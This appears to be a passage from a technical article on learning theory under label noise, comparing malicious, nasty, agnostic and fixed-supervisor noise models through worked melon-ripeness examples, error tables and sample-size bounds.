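- If the label in the batch is "ripe", 60% of the rules fit it and have a loss of 4(1 − q), while the other 40% have a loss of −2. The average is at most zero if q is at least 2/3.
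- If the label is "unripe", 40% of the rules fit it and have a loss of 4q, while the other 60% have a loss of −2. The average is at most zero if q is at most 3/4.

Any q between 66.7% and 75% therefore works for both labels. Drawing a rule from the lottery would give the student a q of 60%, which is too low, while always following the majority of the rules would give 100%, which is too high.

The hypothesis also has to be simple, because otherwise a good result on the batch may not carry over to new melons. Blanc therefore builds it from majorities of a few rules. Drawing seven rules from the lottery and taking their majority vote gives nearly the right probabilities, but favors the more common answer slightly too strongly when the rules are almost evenly split. A majority of five favors it too weakly. Blanc therefore uses a majority of seven with probability 16/19 and a single rule with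 probability 3/19.

| Share of rules that answer "ripe" | Allowed range for q | Single rule | Majority of seven | Blanc's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51.96% to 52.04% | 51% | 52.19% | 52.00% |
| 60% | 66.7% to 75% | 60% | 71.0% | 69.3% |
| 80% | 87.5% to 100% | 80% | 96.7% | 94.0% |

The VC dimension of the class of all majorities of seven is at most a constant times d, so on the order of d/ε² examples are enough to get within ε of the limit. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, this is 100,000 examples, ignoring constants. A student that accepts 0.51 times η/(1 − η) instead of 0.5 times needs only about d/ε examples, or 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. At a noise rate of 20%, that means accepting 12.75% instead of 12.5%.

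The minimax theorem only shows that a good hypothesis exists. To find one, Blanc uses a short algorithm:

1. Start with a lottery that always picks the same rule, which can be any rule in the class.
2. Form the mixture of majorities from the current lottery.
3. Use ERM to find the rule with the largest loss against this hypothesis. In this search, each label counts between one and three times, with more weight on labels that the current hypothesis tends to get wrong.
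4. Stop if the largest loss is at most ε. Otherwise, add the rule to the lottery and go back to step 2.

Each new rule gets a smaller weight than the one before, and the algorithm stops after about 1/ε rounds. It is therefore efficient whenever ERM is efficient for the class. The algorithm doesn't require the value of η.

The majorities usually fall outside the class, and Blanc proves that the student can't always avoid this. For one class of VC dimension 1, no randomized choice among the rules in the class reaches the limit, even with unlimited data. ERM, by contrast, reaches the deterministic limit with a single rule from the class.

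### The cost of getting close to the limit

Suppose the student has to achieve a true error of ε = 25%. A deterministic student can do this only if the noise rate is below ε/(1 + ε) = 20%. Let Δ be the distance between this limit and the actual noise rate, so that Δ is one percentage point at η = 19%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that a deterministic student needs at least on the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

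examples, up to logarithmic factors.

The first term reflects how many examples the student needs to tell honest examples from forgeries at the disputed input. At η = 19%, honest melons that read 65 make up 0.81 × 25% = 20.25% of the data and forged ones make up 19%, so the student has to detect a gap of 1.25 percentage points. With ε/Δ² = 2,500 examples, the standard deviation of the measured gap is also about 1.25 points, so the student needs several times as many to be reasonably sure. At η = 19.9%, the gap is a tenth as large and the student needs a hundred times as many examples.

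The second term depends on how rich the class is. At η = 19%, the adversary can still make the labels completely uninformative at an input that occurs with probability 0.19/0.81 = 23.5%. A student that guesses wrong there can err on only another 1.5% of inputs and still meet its target. If those 1.5% consist of about d rare inputs with unrelated labels, the student has to see most of them, which takes on the order of d/Δ examples.

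ERM reaches the limit but can use more examples than necessary near it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, an earlier paper on these sample sizes, shows that ERM needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples when Δ is small compared with ε. For d = 10 and η = 19.9%, this is 2.5 million, compared with 260,000 from the general lower bound. The paper also gives an algorithm that matches the general lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for the class of all subsets of d elements.

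A noise rate of 20% does not sharply increase the number of examples a randomized student needs. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives an algorithm that tolerates slightly more noise than ε/(1 + ε) with about d/ε examples, up to logarithms, which is roughly what a student needs with uncorrupted data. The limit for randomized students is 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 33.3% in the example. Close to that limit, a student needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples, where Δ is the distance between the noise rate and the limit. At a fixed noise rate, this grows in the same way as the d/ε² in Blanc's theorem, where ε is instead the distance between the student's error and the lowest possible error, so no other algorithm can get that close to the limit with fewer examples, apart from constants and logarithms.

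## How much worse is it when the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt?

A malicious adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole batch before choosing which examples to corrupt. At a noise rate of 20%, this choice raises the lowest error that a deterministic student can guarantee from 25% to 40%.

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999; journal version 2002) introduced the nasty noise model, in which the adversary knows the target, the distribution and the student's algorithm. In a batch of 1,000 examples with η = 20%, it replaces about 200, usually within 25 of that number. A malicious adversary can corrupt just as many but leaves a fair sample of clean examples, whereas a nasty one can remove the clean examples that the student needs most.

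### When only the labels can change

Under nasty classification noise, the adversary also sees the batch but can change only the labels. Under agnostic noise, it must choose a labeling function f before any examples are drawn.

A nasty classification adversary can imitate an agnostic one by changing the label of each melon in the batch that f labels differently. Any student that can learn under nasty classification noise can therefore learn under agnostic noise. The converse is less obvious, because an adversary who sees the batch can exploit chance patterns in it.

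For example, suppose a packing house wants to estimate how many growers supply it, and all growers send equally many melons. If there are a million growers, a batch of 5,000 melons should contain about a dozen pairs from the same grower, and the number of pairs indicates the number of growers. An adversary who can see the batch and remove 10% of it can eliminate the pairs by taking one melon from each, but an adversary who has to decide in advance which growers' melons to remove can't.

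*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Gregory Valiant, 2024) proves that seeing the batch gives an adversary only a limited advantage if the student collects a much larger batch than it needs and trains on a random subsample. The adversary sees the large batch but doesn't know which examples the student will keep, so most of the chance patterns it could exploit there don't carry over to the subsample.

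Suppose an algorithm uses n examples against an adversary who commits in advance. If the adversary instead sees the batch and can change only labels, it is enough to subsample from a batch on the order of n⁴/ε⁴, where ε limits how much the algorithm's chance of success can change. If the adversary can also change inputs, the batch must grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of possible examples. The subsampled algorithm is efficient whenever the original is. But n⁴ is a trillion when n = 1,000, so the theorem shows what is possible in polynomial time and is little help in deciding how many labels to buy. Some increase is unavoidable for certain tasks. With N growers, about √N melons are enough against an adversary who plans the removals in advance, but the student needs about N, up to logarithmic factors, against one who sees the batch.

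*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) had already proved the equivalence for statistical query algorithms. It points out that many papers on agnostic learning describe an adversary who corrupts the sample, although in the original definition the adversary commits in advance. Because of the equivalence, this difference rarely matters if we only care about which problems have efficient algorithms.

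### Why no deterministic student gets below 2η

Suppose that 60% of melons read 80 and 40% read 65, that the mark for ripeness is either 60 or 70, and that the noise rate is 20%. For every melon at 65, the adversary tosses a fair coin and changes the label on heads. Each melon in the batch then gets a wrong label with probability 40% × ½ = 20%, as the model allows.

| Example | Share of the data if the mark is 60 | Share of the data if the mark is 70 |
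|---|---|---|
| Reads 80, labeled "ripe" | 60% | 60% |
| Reads 65, labeled "ripe" | 20% | 20% |
| Reads 65, labeled "unripe" | 20% | 20% |

The data are the same in both cases. A deterministic hypothesis must give all melons at 65 the same label, so it mislabels 40% of all melons under one of the two marks.

For a general η, the adversary needs two possible targets that differ on a single input of probability 2η. It changes half of that input's labels, so the two targets' labels appear equally often and the student can't tell which target is correct. This corrupts only a fraction η of the examples on average. Bshouty and colleagues proved the 2η limit for every nontrivial class. Under malicious noise, the disputed input could have a probability of only η/(1 − η), or 25% in this example, because the adversary had to offset honest examples that it couldn't remove. Under nasty noise, each corruption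 can replace a correct label with a wrong one.

This adversary changes no inputs and labels each example without using the rest of the batch. It could have fixed its labeling function in advance, so the 2η limit also holds for nasty classification noise and agnostic noise.

ERM reaches the limit in all three models. In a batch of 1,000 examples with 200 corruptions, the target disagrees with at most 200 labels, so the hypothesis that ERM picks does too. If we restore the 200 original examples, this hypothesis may be wrong on all of them as well, for a total of at most 400 errors on the 1,000 original examples, or 40%. Bshouty and colleagues showed that for any class of finite VC dimension, a reasonable number of examples is enough to bring the error as close to 2η as we like. ERM may be slow, but they also found efficient learners for a fairly wide family of classes.

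### What changes without a heavy point

The lower bound depends on 40% of the melons all reading 65. Suppose instead that the disputed 40% consists of 40,000 different inputs, each with a probability of 0.001%, and that the two possible targets disagree on all of them. The adversary can still label them by coin toss. But the student can also toss a coin for each input in advance and fix the results as its hypothesis, as it could under malicious noise. This deterministic hypothesis is right on 20,000 of the disputed inputs, give or take a few hundred, whichever target is correct, so its true error is close to 20%.

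Blanc proves that fixing the coin tosses in this way adds at most on the order of √(p · ln(1/δ)) to the error, where p is the probability of the most common input. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.7 percentage points when p = 0.001% and δ = 1%, but more than 100 when p = 40%, which makes the bound useless. The student can compute each of the 40,000 coin tosses from a short random seed instead of storing them all, because the proof only requires small groups of tosses to be independent.

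The lower bound of 2η therefore applies to data with very common inputs. For data such as photographs, where hardly any input occurs twice, the limits for randomized hypotheses also apply to deterministic students.

### The best randomized guarantee when only labels change

As under malicious noise, the student can halve the error it can guarantee by flipping a fair coin to decide its answer on the disputed input. The error falls from 40% to 20%, and no biased coin does better for both marks. In general, no student can guarantee an error below η. Blanc proved in 2026 that a student can reach η, up to sampling error, under both nasty classification noise and agnostic noise.

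As with malicious noise, Blanc's proof relies on finding a hypothesis that satisfies a condition for every rule c in the class. Here, the condition is that the student disagrees with c at most as often as c disagrees with the labels. The target is one of these rules and disagrees with at most about a fraction η of the labels, so the student's true error is at most about η.

In the same notation as for malicious noise, with y for the label and g(x) for the student's average answer, the student disagrees with c with probability (1 − average of c(x)g(x))/2, and the labels disagree with c with probability (1 − average of c(x)y)/2. The student therefore exceeds its allowance by at most ε if

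average of c(x) · (y − g(x)) ≤ 2ε for every rule c in the class.

In research on algorithmic fairness, the same condition is called multiaccuracy. There, groups of people take the place of the rules, and the condition is used to prevent predictions from being systematically too high or too low for certain groups.

To keep its worst-case error low, a student may have to choose a hypothesis outside the class. Suppose melons come in five equally common varieties, and the student knows that exactly one variety is ripe. An adversary with η = 20% can label every melon "unripe", which hides the ripe variety. If the student must pick one variety as ripe, even at random, then for at least one of the five possible targets it picks the wrong variety with probability at least 80%. A wrong pick mislabels two of the five varieties, so the student's expected error for that target is at least 32%. A student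 that calls every melon unripe errs on only 20%, even though it knows that this rule can't be correct.

Blanc's algorithm is efficient if empirical risk minimization (ERM) is. Getting its error within ε of η takes on the order of d/ε⁴ labels, up to logarithmic factors, but getting within ε of 1.01η takes only about d/ε. With d = 10, ε = 5% and η = 20%, and ignoring constants and logarithms, aiming for within ε of 20.2% instead of 20% reduces the number of labels from 1.6 million to 200.

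In these models, η is also the labeler's maximum error rate. Against the worst such labeler, the best possible guarantee is that the student's error rate will be about the same as the labeler's, but a deterministic student's may be twice as high.

### The textbook guarantee measures something else

Textbook results on agnostic learning show that ERM achieves an error of OPT + ε, without a factor of two or randomization. These results measure error against the labels. This is appropriate if we want to predict the labels themselves, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, and the best rule in the class is only a benchmark.

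In the example with the disputed melons at 65, three hypotheses have the same disagreement rate:

| Hypothesis | Disagreement with the labels | True error if the mark is 60 | True error if the mark is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 60 | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Threshold of 70 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Fair coin at 65 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

All three hypotheses satisfy the textbook guarantee, since no hypothesis can predict a fair coin. ERM may return either threshold. Only the third hypothesis has true error at most η in both cases, so randomization helps against the target but not against the labels.

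### The best randomized guarantee when inputs can change

Under nasty noise, the optimal error is 3η/2 if the student doesn't know the distribution of the inputs. Blanc proved this, closing the gap that Bshouty and colleagues had left between the 2η that ERM achieves and a lower bound of η for randomized hypotheses.

The upper bound comes from Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise, which works here unchanged. In a batch of 1,000 with 200 corruptions, it makes at most 100 expected errors on the 800 uncorrupted examples. The student may also be wrong on all 200 examples that the adversary removed, since it never sees them. The total is at most 300 expected errors on the original 1,000, or 30%.

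To show that the student can't avoid this, Blanc constructs a case in which the adversary hides a common input among many rare ones. Suppose there are 1,001 varieties of melon, any combination of which may be ripe. With η = 20%, the student sees the following:

- Variety A makes up about 40% of the batch, and half of these melons have the label "ripe".
- Each of the other 1,000 varieties makes up about 0.06% of the batch, and all the melons of one variety have the same label.

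In reality, A makes up only 20% of all melons, and B, one of the 1,000 varieties that appear rare, makes up another 20%. The adversary has removed the original examples of B and replaced nearly all of them with falsely labeled examples of A. It has replaced the rest with mislabeled examples of B, so few that B appears as rare as the other varieties.

The student can do no better than a coin toss on A, which adds 10 percentage points to its error. It also gets B wrong, which adds another 20, because any of the 1,000 varieties could be B and their labels are nearly all correct. Reversing its answers on all 1,000 would remove the 20 points of error on B but add 60 on the rest. The total error is therefore 30%. The adversary doesn't need to see the batch to do this. The construction works for any class of large VC dimension and gives a lower bound of 3η/2 minus a term of order 1/d. Once η reaches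 a third, 3η/2 is 50%, which the student could match by guessing at random.

If the student knows how common each variety is, it can tell that B, which should make up a fifth of the batch, is almost absent. It can then toss a coin for both A and B, for an error of 10% + 10% = 20%. Blanc proves that a student who knows the distribution can achieve an error of η in general. For every rule c, the student estimates what fraction of the examples the adversary must have corrupted if c is the target, then looks for a hypothesis that disagrees with each c at most that often.

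The estimate combines wrong labels with unusual inputs. Suppose 10% of melons normally have a reading of 65, but 30% of the batch does. If another 5% of the batch has other readings and labels that disagree with c, the adversary must have corrupted at least 35% − 10% = 25% of the batch, apart from sampling error. Counting only the wrong labels could miss most of this corruption.

A sample of unlabeled melons can replace the full description of the distribution, as long as the adversary hasn't touched it. With d = 10 and ε = 5%, the algorithm needs roughly 4,000 labeled examples and 1.6 million unlabeled ones, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Unlabeled data are usually easy to collect, so this could be a good trade, but someone has to check that they are genuine. No efficient version of this algorithm is known, even for classes where ERM is easy, and Blanc leaves finding one as an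 open problem.

The table gives the lowest true error that a student can guarantee at η = 20%, leaving out sampling error.

| Noise model | Deterministic hypothesis | Randomized hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 25% | 12.5% |
| Nasty, distribution unknown | 40% | 30% |
| Nasty, distribution known or trusted unlabeled data available | 40% | 20% |
| Nasty classification | 40% | 20% |
| Agnostic | 40% | 20% |

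(The deterministic limits assume that there may be heavy points. If error under agnostic noise meant disagreement with the labels, both entries in the last row would be 20%.)

A randomized student can get its error below the noise rate η only under malicious noise. If the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt or which labels to falsify, no student can guarantee an error below η.

### One algorithm can't be optimal for every kind of noise

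ERM is the best deterministic method in every row of the table. A randomized student has to choose which noise model to optimize for, because the best answer for the same data can depend on the noise model.

Suppose that 70% of the student's examples read 80 and are labeled "ripe", 20% read 65 and are labeled "ripe", and 10% read 65 and are labeled "unripe". There are two ways in which these data could have come about:

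- **Malicious noise at 10%.** Melons at 65 are ripe, and the adversary has invented all the "unripe" ones. Honest melons at 65 then make up 20/90 = 22.2% of all melons. To stay within the optimal error of 5.6%, the student must answer "ripe" at 65 at least 75% of the time.
- **Agnostic noise at 20%.** Melons at 65 are unripe, and the labeler gets two thirds of them wrong. They make up 30% of all melons. To stay within the optimal error of 20%, the student must answer "ripe" at 65 at most 66.7% of the time.

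No algorithm that uses only the data can meet both requirements. Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise is a reasonable compromise for a student that doesn't know which noise model applies. When η is at most a third, it guarantees an error of at most 3η/2 under all the models in the table, which is better than any deterministic student can guarantee under nasty or agnostic noise.

### Efficient students and unknown distributions

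With unlimited time, a student can get its error down to a small multiple of η under either malicious or nasty noise. In 2025, Blanc and colleagues asked whether every class that an efficient algorithm can learn with malicious noise can also be learned efficiently with nasty noise.

Two general methods gave some reason to doubt it, because they were known to work only for malicious noise. One is a form of boosting by Rocco Servedio. The other, by Kearns and Li, takes any efficient algorithm that learns from m correct examples and makes it tolerate malicious noise at a rate of order (log m)/m. For m = 1,000, this is about 0.7%, ignoring constants. Without such a method, the noise rate has to be well below 1/m, or 0.1%, so that the batch probably contains no corrupted examples.

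For students that have to work with any distribution, Blanc and colleagues proved that the two kinds of noise are nearly equivalent. If an efficient algorithm achieves an error of τ with malicious noise at rate η, then another efficient algorithm achieves

1.01 · (τ(1 − η) + η)

with nasty noise at the same rate. At η = 20%, and leaving out the factor of 1.01, this turns an error of 25% into 40% and one of 12.5% into 30%. These are the optimal values in the table, so the formula can't be improved by more than the 1%. Both of the general methods now also work for nasty noise.

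The proof splits the nasty adversary's attack into two steps, removing examples and then adding forgeries. Suppose the adversary removes every melon between 60 and 70. The rest of the batch is still an honest sample, but from a distribution without such melons. An algorithm that tolerates malicious noise under every distribution can therefore learn from this batch, even after the forgeries are added. Its guarantee covers only the remaining fraction 1 − η of melons, and it may be wrong on all the others, which adds η to the error. Blanc and Valiant's subsampling then extends the result from an adversary who commits in advance to one who sees the batch.

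The proof also has to ensure that the student succeeds with high probability. The usual way to raise an algorithm's probability of success is to run it on several separate batches, test the hypotheses on fresh examples, and keep the best one. A nasty adversary sees all the batches and the test examples, so it can coordinate its corruptions to make a bad hypothesis do well in the test. Blanc and colleagues show that the usual method can fail for this reason, and give a different method that works.

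### Efficient students and a known distribution

Nasty noise can be much harder to learn from than malicious noise when the student only has to succeed on one known distribution. Assuming one-way functions exist, Blanc and colleagues constructed, for any number r, a class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately with malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. Both results are for uniformly distributed inputs.

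In their class, the labels of some inputs spell out a secret codeword, with many inputs for each bit. The labels of the other inputs look random, but a student that knows the codeword can compute them after trying a small number of possibilities. An efficient student therefore has to recover the codeword from the first group, and the two adversaries can damage it in different ways:

- The malicious adversary can't remove honest examples. It can only add examples that contradict them, and the contradictions warn the student that this bit is unreliable. The student treats the bit as missing.
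- The nasty adversary can change a bit everywhere it appears in the batch, so that the student sees a consistent but wrong value.

The codewords contain very few ones. The nasty adversary can turn all of them into zeros, which makes every codeword look the same, and the student learns nothing. If bits are missing instead, the student can list a few possible codewords and keep the one that best predicts the labels in the second group. If 1% of the bits are ones and the code can tolerate the loss of 5%, the nasty adversary needs only about a fifth of the corruptions that the student could tolerate under malicious noise.

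This doesn't contradict the result for unknown distributions. A student that had to work with every distribution would fail even without noise, because in some distributions the inputs for the ones never occur.

Blanc and colleagues call their class artificial and describe a common type of algorithm for which the gap is small. An algorithm of this type ignores contradictory examples, meaning that its output stays the same when someone adds two examples with the same input and opposite labels. Algorithms that use the data only to estimate how strongly functions of the input correlate with the label have this property, because the two examples cancel out. If an efficient algorithm of this type tolerates malicious noise at rate η on a given distribution, then for any constant c below one half, some efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at rate cη with almost the same error. For example,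 if the first algorithm tolerates 20% malicious noise, the second can tolerate 9.9% nasty noise.

The factor of two arises because a malicious adversary needs two forged examples to imitate each replacement a nasty adversary makes. It first adds a copy of the honest example with the opposite label, which cancels the original, and then adds the forgery it wants the student to see. Blanc and colleagues prove that the factor can't be improved if one-way functions exist.

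In the class with the secret codeword, the successful student uses contradictions to find where the adversary has corrupted the data. Whether this helps a student learn any natural class is still an open question.

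## What is guaranteed to a student that sees only one supervisor's labels?

Under agnostic noise, no student can guarantee an error below η, because an adversary may choose which examples are mislabeled. The same limit applies if all we know about the supervisor is its error rate, even though real supervisors usually aren't adversaries. The supervisor may be a grader with a slightly wrong idea of ripeness, or a small language model that answers every question as well as it can.

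### A supervisor that always gives the same answer

Let g(x) be the label that the supervisor g gives to input x. The supervisor is either always right or always wrong on any one input, so its flip rate there is 0 or 1. If it is wrong on some inputs, neither random classification noise nor Massart noise describes it.

Unlike under Massart noise, asking g the same question again doesn't help, because g makes the same mistake every time. A language model that chooses its answers partly at random may answer the same question differently, but its majority answer is still a fixed label that may be wrong.

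In *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models*, Jabbari, Holte and Zilles let the flip rate depend in any way on the input, the target and the distribution. They expect flip rates above 1/2 to occur in realistic cases.

Of the standard models, agnostic noise fits the supervisor g, with η equal to g's true error. Malicious noise fits only a supervisor that also chooses the inputs, such as a model that writes both the exercises and the answers. Applying results for malicious noise to g would overstate what the student is guaranteed. Under malicious noise with η = 10%, a randomized student can get its error down to 5.6%, but this requires the corrupted examples to be a random tenth of the data. The result doesn't carry over to g, whose mistakes may all lie in one part of the input space.

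One advantage of fixed labels is that a student can safely memorize them if it only has to predict the labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies how many labels this saves when they come from a fixed function that may lie outside the class. Take a class with d = 10 in which no two rules differ on more than 1,000 inputs. For a student's rate of agreement with the labels to come within 0.1 percentage points of the best rule's in the class, the paper's bound requires about 46,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The general bound, which allows for random labels, is 10 million.

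Ben-David and colleagues treat the fixed function as the truth, for example when a detailed medical scan establishes whether an abnormality is present. If the function is a fallible supervisor, the student may be memorizing the supervisor's mistakes.

### Two targets with the same labels

We can prove the limit for a fixed supervisor by adapting the classical arguments for malicious and nasty noise. Let c₀ and c₁ be two rules in the class that differ on a region of probability 2η, made up of two halves, A and B, each of probability η. The supervisor g labels A as c₀ does, B as c₁ does, and everything outside the region as both rules do.

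1. If the target is c₀, g is wrong exactly on B. If the target is c₁, g is wrong exactly on A. Its true error is η in both cases.
2. The student receives random inputs x with labels g(x). Neither depends on which rule is the target, so the student's data, and therefore its hypotheses, have the same distribution in both cases.
3. At every input in the region, c₀ and c₁ give opposite labels, so any answer is wrong for exactly one of the two targets. The student's true errors for the two targets therefore add up to at least 2η, and at least one of them is η or more.

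The proof doesn't depend on the number of labels, the student's running time or its training method, and it also covers randomized students. Since it holds for every batch, the student can't rely on a lucky sample, and for at least one of the two targets its error is at least η with probability at least one half.

Suppose η = 10%, the mark for ripeness is either 60 or 80, and the grader calls melons ripe from 70 upward. If the mark is 60, this is the strict grader from before. If the mark is 80, the same grader is too lenient and passes unripe melons between 70 and 80. The table shows the outcome for students that return different thresholds.

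| Student's threshold | True error if the mark is 60 | True error if the mark is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 20% |
| 65 | 5% | 15% |
| 70 (same as the grader) | 10% | 10% |
| 75 | 15% | 5% |
| 80 | 20% | 0% |

A student with a threshold of 65 beats the grader by five points if the mark is 60 and loses to it by five points if the mark is 80. The same trade-off holds in general for the two targets in the proof. Each time the student disagrees with g inside the region, it corrects a mistake for one target and adds one for the other. Each time it disagrees with g outside the region, it adds a mistake for both. Any gain over g on one target therefore comes with at least as large a loss on the other.

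The grader in this example just applies its own rule, without knowing that two marks are possible or adjusting its labels to mislead the student. The student can't tell from these labels which of two truths holds, because the rule is equally compatible with both.

Jabbari and colleagues state that, under any kind of label noise, no student can tell two targets apart if their noisy labels have the same distribution. The student's error for one of them is then at least half the share of inputs on which the two targets differ.

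### Copying the supervisor is the safest choice

A student that copies g has a true error of exactly η for both targets, so copying reaches the limit. A student can't copy an arbitrary function exactly from a finite number of labels, but Blanc's algorithm for agnostic noise achieves an error within ε of η.

The 2η limit for deterministic students in the previous section relied on a very common input whose labels were half "ripe" and half "unripe". A fixed supervisor gives every melon with the same reading the same label, so it can't produce that split. With enough labels, a deterministic student can also reach η.

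A student that has to choose a rule from the class may do worse. Suppose the packing house tells its student that 60 and 80 are the only marks in use, and the student must return one of them. Each disagrees with 10% of the grader's labels, so ERM may return either. If the student returns the wrong one, it errs on 20% of melons, twice as many as the grader. Although the information about the two marks is correct, a student that ignored it and returned 70 would have a better guarantee.

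In this case, the student could also toss a coin to choose between 60 and 80, which gives an expected error of 10%. With more candidates, choosing one from the class at random isn't always enough, as the five-variety example showed. With ten varieties, a supervisor that calls everything unripe mislabels 10% of melons, and Blanc's bound for students that pick one variety as ripe is 2η(1 − η), or 18%.

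### When the rules in the class are far apart

The proof requires two rules in the class that differ on a fraction 2η of the inputs. If every two rules differ on more than that, the student can recover the target exactly, no matter which inputs the supervisor mislabels.

To see why, let c be the target and c′ any other rule in the class. Wherever c and c′ differ, g disagrees with one of them. Since c and c′ differ on a share of inputs greater than 2η, the shares on which g disagrees with each must add up to more than 2η. g disagrees with c on a share η, so it disagrees with c′ on more than η. The target therefore disagrees with the supervisor less often than any other rule does, and ERM finds it once the sample is large enough.

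Parities are a class of this kind. On uniformly random strings of bits, any two parities disagree on half of all inputs, so the condition holds for every supervisor with an error below 25%. For strings of 100 bits and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

m ≥ 2 ln(2¹⁰⁰/δ) / (1/2 − 2η)²

labels are enough. This is about 1,600 labels for a supervisor with an error of 10%, 14,500 at 20%, and 360,000 at 24%. The student then has a true error of zero. With random flips, by comparison, it could recover the parity at any noise rate below 50%. The figures also say nothing about running time, and no efficient algorithm is known for parities even when the flips are random.

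At a 25% error rate, a supervisor's labels can match one parity on half of the inputs where two parities disagree and match the other on the rest, so the student can't tell which parity is correct. Coding theory has the same threshold. *On metric properties of maps between Hamming spaces and related graph homomorphisms* (2015) explains that a receiver can recover a unique message if an adversary corrupts less than a quarter of the transmitted bits. Beyond a quarter, if the code carries a useful amount of information, the receiver can only narrow the message down to a short list.

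Most familiar classes don't meet the condition. There is always another threshold between any two, and we can move the boundary of a halfspace by as little as we like. For these classes, we can't expect exact recovery, but the student may still be able to get its error well below η.

### How widely the possible targets spread

Suppose the student has seen enough labels to know g(x) for every input x, and also knows that g errs on at most a share η of inputs. The target could then be any rule in the class that differs from g on at most a share η of inputs. We call these rules the candidates, and define the distance between two rules as the share of inputs on which they differ.

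The labels give the student no further information about which candidate is correct. To minimize its worst-case error, the student should return a hypothesis whose distance to the farthest candidate is as small as possible. That distance, called the radius of the set of candidates, is the lowest error the student can guarantee. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) describes the same principle for reconstructing an unknown function from a limited number of measurements.

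The diameter of the set is the distance between the two candidates farthest apart. *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation* (2026) notes that the radius of any bounded set lies between half its diameter and its full diameter. A student can therefore return any candidate and have at most twice the lowest guaranteed error, which is useful because finding the exact middle is often too hard in practice.

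Here, the radius is also at most η, because g is within η of every candidate. The gap between the radius and η depends on the class and on where g makes mistakes. The table compares four supervisors, each with an error of at most 10%.

| Class | Supervisor | Candidates | Lowest guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Calls melons ripe from 70 upward | Marks from 60 to 80 | 10% |
| Thresholds | As above, but also calls everything over 95 unripe | Marks from 65 to 75 | 5% |
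| One ripe variety out of ten | Calls everything unripe | All ten varieties | 10% |
| Parities | Any | Only the target | 0% |

The supervisor in the second row rejects very sweet melons, those above 95. No threshold can reproduce this without also rejecting many less sweet melons, so at least 5% of the labels must be wrong. That leaves at most another 5% for a misplaced threshold, so the mark must lie between 65 and 75. A student that returns a threshold of 70 corrects every mistake above 95 and errs on at most 5% of melons.

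A student can't always correct mistakes that its class can't reproduce. In the example of the ten varieties, the supervisor calls every variety unripe and no rule in the student's class does, so the student knows that the supervisor is wrong somewhere, but all ten ways of correcting it are equally plausible.

The rule also shows when a second supervisor would help. Suppose another grader, also with an error of at most 10%, calls melons ripe from 62 upward. Its labels are consistent with marks from 52 to 72, and the first grader's with marks from 60 to 80, so the mark must lie between 60 and 72. The student can guarantee an error of at most 6% by returning 66. If the second grader also used a threshold of 70, its labels would add no information.

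### Knowing how the supervisor errs

The two-target argument assumes that the supervisor would give the same labels for either target, which we sometimes know to be false. If a student knows that its grader always sets the threshold ten points too high, it can subtract ten from the grader's 70 and recover the true threshold of 60 exactly. The true threshold can't be 80, because the grader would then have used 90.

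Jabbari and colleagues turn this into a general method that can succeed where ERM fails. For each rule in the class, the student predicts what the noisy labels would look like if that rule were the target, then chooses the rule whose predicted noisy labels best match the data.

One of their examples can be restated with melons. A quarter of the melons are small and the rest are large. Either all melons are ripe, or only the large ones are, or only the small ones are. Whichever rule is correct, the labeler mislabels 75% of the small melons and 25% of the large ones. If only the large melons are ripe, 75% of the melons of each size are labeled "ripe". ERM then selects the rule that all melons are ripe, because it disagrees with only 25% of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 37.5%.

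A student that knows the labeler's flip rates can do better. If all melons were ripe, 25% of the small ones would be labeled "ripe". If only the small ones were ripe, 25% of each size would be labeled "ripe". Only the target rule predicts 75% for both sizes.

The student can't learn these flip rates from the labels alone. Someone has to study the supervisor's mistakes on inputs with known answers, or have another reason to expect a particular kind of mistake.

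### What a few correct labels change

More labels from g don't help to decide between c₀ and c₁, but a single correct label from the disputed region does, because the two rules give opposite answers there. A random input misses the region with probability 1 − 2η. The probability that m of them all miss it is (1 − 2η)^m, which is at most e^(−2ηm). To bring this down to δ,

m = ln(1/δ)/(2η)

correct labels are enough. With η = 10% and δ = 5%, this is about 15. So 15 random melons with reliable labels can settle a question that a million labels from the grader can't. The number rises as the supervisor gets better, to 30 at η = 5% and 150 at η = 1%, because the disputed region becomes smaller and random inputs hit it less often.

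The student needs even fewer if it can choose which inputs to check. In the threshold example, the grader's labels show that the mark is between 60 and 80, so only melons in that range need checking. Suppose the packing house cuts open a melon that reads 70 and finds it ripe. The mark is then at most 70. If a melon that reads 65 turns out to be unripe, the mark is between 65 and 70, and a threshold of 67.5 errs on at most 2.5% of melons, compared with the 10% guaranteed before the two checks.

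*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) introduced semi-verified learning, a model for this situation in which the student has a large untrusted data set and a small, carefully checked one. If the untrusted data narrow the possibilities to a list of m candidates, the number of verified examples needed to choose among them grows only logarithmically with m.

Parities show how large the saving can be. Suppose the supervisor's error is 30%, which is too high for exact recovery. By Parseval's identity, if we square 1 minus twice each parity's rate of disagreement with g, the squares add up to 1 over all parities. A parity that disagrees with g on at most 30% of inputs contributes at least 0.16 to this sum, so there are at most six such parities. A correct label rules out each wrong candidate with probability one half, so seven correct labels identify the target with probability above 95%. Without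 the supervisor, a student would need about 100 correct labels for strings of 100 bits. It could then find the parity quickly by Gaussian elimination, whereas finding the six candidates from g's labels may take far too long.

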